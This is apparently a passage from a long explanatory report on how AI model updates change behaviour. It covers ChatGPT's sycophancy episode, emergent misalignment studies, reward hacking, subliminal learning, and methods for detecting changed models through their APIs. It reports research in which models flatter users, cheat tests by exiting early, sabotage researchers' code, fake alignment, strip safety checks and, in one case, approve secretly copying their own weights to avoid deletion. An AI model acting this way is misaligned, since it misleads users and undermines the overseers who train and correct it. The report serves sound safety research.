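OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer volunteers an early version, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to offer a choice of personalities and give more attention to long-term satisfaction.

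The largest change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. All these figures are OpenAI's own, and it called the A/B results preliminary.

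A model can also hack a reward meant to reduce sycophancy, by learning to avoid only the flattery that the scoring system recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that making crude flattery subtler was a large short-term improvement, but warns that flattery users don't notice could be more dangerous.

More than 170 mental health experts helped with the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that unsatisfactory responses to people in distress fell by 65% to 80%. By November, customers could choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly". As it promised, OpenAI has also announced some updates that didn't change a model's name, such as the one to GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026.

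OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. Some people found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Flattery in later models

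Independent researchers also found less flattery in GPT-5. In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had a language model play a user who brought up conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT and rated the strength of every instance of overt praise or sycophancy in the replies from 1 to 3. The ratings for each reply added up to an average of 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5 (Klem and Peters, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026).

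That is a fall of about 53%, which is smaller than OpenAI's figures, but the conversations were designed to provoke trouble. GPT-5 was still more likely to flatter the user than to push back. Each model had only 14 conversations in the app, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. The test also used a different version of GPT-4o from the one OpenAI withdrew in April.

Klem and Peters studied a less obvious form of sycophancy, which includes softening deserved criticism and accepting a user's one-sided account. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 1,000 conflicts told from both sides. For the conflicts, they counted an answer as sycophantic if the chatbot told both parties that they were not at fault. The table combines these measures and compares the public apps with the API.

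| Model | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Most earlier studies tested models through the API, so they may have underestimated the flattery that ordinary users of some chatbots receive. System prompts that ask for a warm manner could explain the difference, though the experiment could not identify the cause. The high rates may also overstate the flattery, because a gentle reply to someone who has behaved badly may simply be tactful.

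*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish tact from flattery. Simulated users repeated requests and applied pressure over five messages, and a model failed the sycophancy test if, for example, it abandoned a well-supported view without new evidence. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of scenarios. The other seven models ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so these are not the failure rates in everyday conversations.

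Of the failures they identified, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test that stops after that reply would miss most of them.

A system prompt telling Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy failures to 3.1%. But on a separate set of scenarios, the rate at which it failed to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making the replies colder. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

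We can't combine these results into a trend because each study measured something different. Conlon and Schwardmann provide a better comparison over time because they sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. They found no clear change between older and newer models, though they looked only at first replies. The evidence therefore shows a substantial fall between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but no steady decline across the industry.

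### A quick recovery or a public test

In OpenAI's defence, it acted quickly. It recognised the problem two days after completing the rollout, reduced it that night and began the rollback the next day. It could restore the previous checkpoint without first working out the cause. Willison called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good report on a service failure.

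Critics can reply that OpenAI tested the update on the public. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI released the model to them without testing it for sycophancy or properly announcing the update, even though some of its testers had doubts. The A/B test had not revealed the problem, so the company discovered it only after releasing the model to everyone.

The harm is hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The cases were not limited to the few days when HH was in use, and they do not show what that version caused. Altman had been receiving strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

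Both sides are partly right, but OpenAI quickly fixed only the most obvious flattery. The rollback returned users to GG, which was also too sycophantic, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default model until August. OpenAI could have returned to a version from before March, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

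## Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

ChatGPT began to flatter people after OpenAI started rewarding answers that people liked, so that side effect was related to the training. The connection is much less obvious in experiments where researchers trained a model to misbehave in one narrow way and it began to misbehave on subjects that the training never touched. They call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with its developers' intentions, which in these experiments usually means giving hostile, deceptive or dangerous answers.

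### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant writes code with a security hole without mentioning it. For example, the code might copy a visitor's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker read or delete the data.

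The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned GPT-4o sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or suggested something dangerous to a bored user. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report a rate of bad answers of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the results were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. At the second rate, which is the fairer estimate, someone who asked ten such questions would have about a 46% chance of at least one bad answer (1 − 0.94¹⁰).

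The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets.

| What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Hostile answers on other subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help with code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Insecure code for teaching, such as a security class | The same insecure code | Practically none |
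| Ordinary help with code | Secure code | Practically none |

The code in the first two rows is identical, so the code alone can't have caused the hostile answers. Only the request differs, and it changes what the code suggests about its author. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program seems malicious, but giving the same code to a teacher is helpful. The models seem to have generalised from this apparent intent.

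A calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a model's answers are a blend of two characters, 99.9% helpful and 0.1% malicious. Suppose also that, on ordinary requests, the helpful character writes insecure code 2% of the time and the malicious one 60% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 60/2, or 30. Its share rises to 2.9% after one example, 47% after two and 96% after three. But if the user asks for insecure code, both characters might write it 60% of the time. The blend then stays the same, however many examples the model is trained on.

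Gradient descent doesn't follow this rule exactly, and it needs far more examples. But it also strengthens whatever makes the training answers more likely, and a malicious character would make them more likely only in the first dataset.

### A character already in the weights

This explanation assumes that the model could already produce a malicious character before fine-tuning. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for one inside GPT-4o. They first showed that bad advice about health, law or car maintenance causes the same effect as insecure code. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of a list of 2.1 million. Their search had three steps:

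1. They ran the original and misaligned models on the same questions and measured how active each feature was.
2. They kept 1,000 features whose activity had risen after the bad training.
3. They added each feature to the original model's state, and subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models' states, to see how the answers changed.

The third step uses this formula, with a negative strength for subtraction:

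new state = old state + strength × feature direction

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the misaligned models' bad answers. In this comparison, its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Several other features with strong effects represented sarcasm.

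Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for giving incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which holds too little information to specify a whole character, but it can easily strengthen one the model already has. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

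In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination, but this doesn't show that removing such stories would prevent the effect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how common the bad behaviour was in the first training of small models in an artificial world. On an easy task, this made little difference to how widely the behaviour later spread, though the paper doesn't establish whether the same is true of natural language.

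A rival explanation is that the new training makes the model forget its safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that catastrophic forgetting is hard to separate from the effect. Some forgetting may well occur, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start tended to get worse by a larger amount. But forgetting can't easily explain why the same amount of training on secure code does so little harm. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o without any prior safety training, and it too became broadly misaligned.

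### How quickly more training reverses it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may therefore suppress the malicious character without removing the narrow habit that strengthened it.

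The recovery may also be less reliable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to correct a model's behaviour almost at once. Much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. This criticism probably applies less to OpenAI's secure code than to its health advice, because secure and insecure versions of a program are usually about the same length.

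### From cheating on tests to sabotage

A model can learn reward hacking without anyone writing bad examples for it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or in documents for further training. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, chosen because they allowed cheating. One trick was to end a program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass.

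The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to be aligned while hiding other aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own study, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, its chat answers looked normal, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

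Three remedies worked. These were preventing the model from cheating, using more varied situations in its safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct. The permission works like the request for teaching material in Betley's control, because an assistant that cheats with permission is following instructions.

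OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on code tests and also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. Both scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but that test missed other changes. Compared with similar models that didn't cheat, they more often claimed results from tools they didn't have and removed safety checks when this helped them reach a goal. The toxic feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model.

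Inoculation prompting also has limits. Schreiber and Goldstein report that another team used it to reduce GPT-4.1-mini's misaligned answers from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide the problem until something in the conversation triggers it. According to a review of the evidence in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), harmless prompts can act as triggers, but the remedies do make misbehaviour less frequent when a trigger is present. In a separate experiment that didn't involve emergent misalignment, inoculation prompting made two of six models more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

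### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers. Afterwards the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, and even answers with "Purrfect!", although the numbers never mention cats.

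Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could spread in the same way. They used a teacher that became misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still became misaligned. Traits usually did not pass between models that started from different weights.

The two-weight model used to illustrate forgetting also shows why the starting point matters. A question about cats has the description (0, 1), and a question about numbers has (0.6, 0.8). The shared starting weights are (1, 1), and training the teacher to favour cats has changed its weights to (1, 2).

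The teacher answers the number question with 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A student with the shared starting weights answers 1.4. We train it on the number question until it also answers 2.2, which moves its weights to (1.48, 1.64). Its answer to the cat question rises from 1 to 1.64, although we never trained it on that question. A second student has different starting weights, (3, 1), and answers the number question with 2.6. Training it to answer 2.2 moves its weights to (2.76, 0.68), so its answer to the cat question falls from 1 to 0.68.

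Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights have since changed only slightly, a small enough training step on the teacher's answers moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. This matters for updates because developers often train a new version of a model on answers from an older one, and the two may well have started from the same weights. Removing suspicious words from those answers might not remove the trait.

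It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Researchers have reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and have also seen it in small Qwen and Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the LoRA method of fine-tuning. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation for GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

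### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again. They then trained 12 open models, each on about 5,400 examples of either insecure or secure code, and asked the models to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

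Another model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for good behaviour. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version in two separate runs.

| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
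| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others (4 to 120 billion weights) | No effect | No effect |

Five of the 12 models showed a significant effect in at least one run, but only two showed it in both. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, but small models are not necessarily safe, because the result also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by another team in which models with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* adds that many comparisons between datasets overlook simple settings such as the learning rate.

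Newer models may be more resistant. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds the smallest change in the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. But LoRA may have had less effect on that Qwen model, and the other six showed no consistent trend. All eight also became less coherent after fine-tuning, so some bad answers may reflect lost ability.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and preserved at least 90% of what the model would have learned. A developer would have to test many checkpoints to find where to stop. In some models, early stopping may only hide the problem. When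 given hostile prompts, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

### Predicting side effects before training

It would be cheaper and safer to find such problems in the data before training a model on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. This gave them over 5,000 cases in which a forecaster must predict whether one kind of misbehaviour will increase significantly, and by more than it does after harmless training.

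Leading AI models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for a prediction. A forecaster that guesses at random has a 50% chance of ranking a case with an increase above one without. The best of these models reached 65%, and models predicting their own behaviour did worse than chance.

The researchers then built a system that splits the problem into parts. A language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly the data encourages a given behaviour and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often that behaviour usually increases and how often the model already shows it. On new datasets and stronger models than any it had learned from, the system ranked the cases correctly 80% of the time. It relied mostly on the rating for general misbehaviour, which fits the idea that training strengthens a character.

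This is still far from a reliable warning. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, and the system was right 69.7% of the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. If it is equally accurate on both, then in 100 typical cases it would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 24 of the 78 harmless ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

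Chen and colleagues also used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of training conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, but showed little improvement on a test based on longer conversations.

Checks before training would be especially useful when no person has decided to train the model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments in which a coding agent, without being told to train anything, fixed a faulty application by retraining the model that ran both the application and the agent.

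### Would ordinary training have the same effect?

The effect is much weaker when the training data is more realistic than 6,000 examples of secretly insecure code. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that insecure code caused mild misalignment only when it made up about 75% of the examples, while 25% was enough for bad health advice. They also trained GPT-4o on text written by people, including insecure code from public projects and wrong answers to mathematics questions. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned.

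The example with two characters suggests why a small share of bad data may do little harm. The helpful character writes a secure answer 98% of the time and the malicious character 40% of the time, so each secure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 0.41. With these invented figures, the malicious character becomes more likely only if insecure code makes up more than about 21% of the data. Human mistakes may also be weaker evidence of bad intent than answers that a model has written to be wrong.

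But a misalignment test may miss the early signs. In OpenAI's mixtures, the toxic feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Anthropic's study is more realistic than the others because it used real training tasks, but the researchers had taught the model about cheating and picked tasks that allowed it. The study shows that cheating in real tasks can spread to other behaviour, but not how often this happens in an ordinary training run.

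Training on news can also change behaviour, even if the documents contain no bad advice. Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, invented a 2027 report concluding that advanced language models are moral persons. He had a language model write 6,903 documents about the report and trained Qwen3-32B on them. He then asked Qwen3-32B 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user because it was unpaid. The share of answers that took the AI's side rose from almost zero to 38%. Putting a summary of the report in the prompt had an even larger effect, so a chatbot that retrieves news with a search tool could change similarly.

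In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the report covered only certain models, not Qwen. In one conversation, it also approved of secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. Its behaviour barely changed in five other scenarios, mostly set in workplaces, that also involved conflicts between people and AIs. Juggins ran only five conversations per scenario with the trained model. The facts were also chosen to be relevant to the model's own status, so most news would probably have much less effect.

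An ordinary overnight update is therefore unlikely to make a chatbot want to enslave humans. It is more likely to make the chatbot slightly more deceptive, particularly if the model has learned to cheat for rewards, and a developer could easily miss that change.

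## Detecting a change in a model from its answers

People outside a company usually can't inspect its chatbot's weights, so they must judge from its answers whether the model has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen sharply. Much of the drop came from a change in how the model answered, and the test made the drop look larger than it was.

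### The prime-number test

The first version of the study used 500 test numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But without doing any mathematics, a model could score 100% on this test by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "composite" (not prime).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers with no prime factor below 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only their usual guess had changed.

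Chen and colleagues then revised their test by adding 500 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000.

| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, asked to reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for the answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

Always giving the same answer now scores 50%. The June version of GPT-4 did little better, because it called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Easy numbers may explain most of the March version's 84.0%. About 67% of the composite numbers in this range are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, scoring about 84% overall. This shortcut would also explain why Narayanan and Kapoor, who left out such easy numbers, found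 so little skill in the March version.

GPT-4 had also largely stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. It also largely skipped the reasoning when Chen and colleagues asked it to count "happy numbers", and its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the June version did slightly better than the March one, scoring about 32% against 27%.

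The model had therefore probably lost a useful behaviour rather than an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this can hurt users just as much as losing an ability, since a prompt that worked in March may fail in June.

### How many questions a test needs

An ordinary update may change a score by only a point or two, which is hard to tell from chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The number of prompts that a tester needs for each version is roughly:

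n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the usual significance level, which gives an unchanged model a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 sets the power, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.3316 ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 prompts per version. A common shortcut, which uses the 80% accuracy for both variance terms, gives about 6,300. With only 500 prompts per version, the tester would miss this fall nearly nine times in ten.

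The prompts must also be independent. A hundred rewordings of one question tell the tester much less than a hundred different questions.

Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the tester can then ignore differences in difficulty between questions. If 5% of the answers change from right to wrong and 3% change from wrong to right, about 1,600 prompts are enough to detect the drop in accuracy.

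A developer who runs 100 separate tests at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms for each unchanged checkpoint. At 34 releases a week, the most that Composer's five-hour cycle allows, that would be about 170 a week. A stricter level of 0.05% per test would keep the chance of any false alarm for a checkpoint below 5%, but each test would then need about 15,500 prompts to detect the same two-point fall. Repeating only the failed tests with new prompts takes less testing and reduces the average number of false alarms per checkpoint from five to 0.25, though a real fall would show up in both rounds only 64% of the time.

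Using more prompts doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI released its April 2025 update without a test for flattery.

### Comparing samples of answers

Testers can also look for any change in the answers, without deciding which skill to measure. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to the same prompts from each version. They then count how often two answers have the same token in the same position:

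distance = agreement within old + agreement within new − 2 × agreement between old and new

Suppose we ask two versions of a model to name a colour in one word. The old version answers "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, while the new one answers "blue" 60% and "green" 40%. Two old answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.56. The distance between the versions is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, which is 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08. For identical versions it would be zero, apart from chance. To allow for chance, the tester can shuffle the old and new answers together many times and count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large. A test that compared only the most likely answers would miss the change, because both versions answer "blue" most often.

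With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as storing the weights less precisely. It was much weaker at detecting a drop from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through them, even when the training data were code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

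In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, the addresses where companies offer a model to other people's software. All 31 were supposed to serve Meta's Llama models, but 11 gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

The test shows that two sets of answers differ, but not why they differ or which set is better. On a coding benchmark, the distance between endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. A pass doesn't prove that a service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, warns that the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

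### Reading the probability of a single token

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens as well as the answer, which makes small changes in a model much easier to detect. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request together with others, so the researchers compared averages over many requests.

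Tests of the method used small open models that had been deliberately altered. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would achieve 50%.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Comparing samples of answers | 67.0% | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |

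The probabilities were enough to detect even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA was harder to detect. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step at the same learning rate.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. They made roughly 375,000 comparisons over a combined 42.8 years of monitoring. Testing at the 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms, so they required a jump at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

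No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

A later method needs only the text of the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which a model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. They then set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, as low as possible:

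odds of token A over token B = e^(difference between their scores ÷ temperature)

If answers A and B have equal scores, the model gives each half the time at any temperature above zero. If an update raises A's score by 0.01, the model gives A 50.25% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 99.995% of the time at 0.001. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can therefore turn an even mix of two answers into the same answer almost every time.

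The researchers use five such prompts and ask each three times. If the tied tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model would give the same answer all three times on one prompt in a quarter of tests, but on all five prompts in only about one test in 1,000. The method was about 90% accurate on deliberately altered models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests.

The method detected eight lasting changes in 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a completely different model. But the researchers found nearly tied prompts on only 78% of the 131 mostly cheap endpoints they searched, and the method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning.

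Very sensitive tests also detect changes that have nothing to do with training. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test designed to ignore such changes. It flagged a completely different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when the reasoning effort changed. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with services that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. It allows for legitimate differences in settings, but the tester needs a copy of the real model's weights.

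### Server faults that look like new weights

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to faults in the servers.

- **Routing.** From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that the company had set up for much longer contexts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread its load made the problem worse, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
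- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code.
- **Token selection.** New code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. Sometimes the servers ignored the most likely token altogether. The bug came and went depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run before.

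About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once that happened, their next requests were likely to go there too, so some people saw a serious decline while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic says its tests did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests would also have made the problem hard to detect. Even if every request sent to the wrong server had produced a wrong answer, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have lowered a score of 80% only to 79.4%. Detecting that drop would have taken about 62,000 prompts per version. At a misrouting rate of 16%, the score would have fallen to 67.2%, and about 180 prompts per version would have been enough.

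The faults were in the serving system, so testing the checkpoint on a correctly configured machine might have shown nothing wrong. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users. Some outside methods might also have missed the third fault. It affected how the servers chose tokens from the probabilities, so the probabilities themselves could have looked normal.

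### Comparing two checkpoints from the inside

Anyone with both sets of weights can quickly check whether they differ by comparing the hashes of the two checkpoint files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. Finding out what the change does is much harder.

Researchers can run the same text through both checkpoints and compare their activations, the numbers that each layer computes. Suppose a layer has the activations (2.0, 1.0) and (0.5, 3.0) for two harmless sentences before an update, and (2.0, 1.6) and (0.6, 3.6) afterwards. The average change is (0.05, 0.6), so the update has mainly shifted the activations in one direction. Researchers can then look for texts whose activations are strong in that direction, or add more of it to the activations and see how the answers change.

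Examining a model's internal activations can reveal a problem before any test of its answers does, as the "toxic persona" feature did in OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4o. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves traces that researchers can interpret. An ordinary update changes many things at once, so its traces are probably harder to interpret.

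A newer tool, the crosscoder, learns a single list of features from both checkpoints. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that a crosscoder gives each feature one direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned one. In principle, this lets researchers distinguish new features from those the models share. But the paper describes the field as immature and questions whether earlier methods would work for the kind of fine-tuning large models undergo.

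Crosscoders may also be a poor choice for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) argues that training the tool directly on the differences between the activations may work better. With either approach, researchers could still miss a backdoor if none of their texts contains the trigger.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each comparison used 100 million pairs of activations, and the researchers changed selected features to check that they affected the answers. A developer who releases a checkpoint every few hours might struggle to repeat this work for each one.

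These comparisons are also relevant to whether fine-tuning teaches a model new abilities. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing abilities. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* describes that evidence as inconclusive.

### Dated versions

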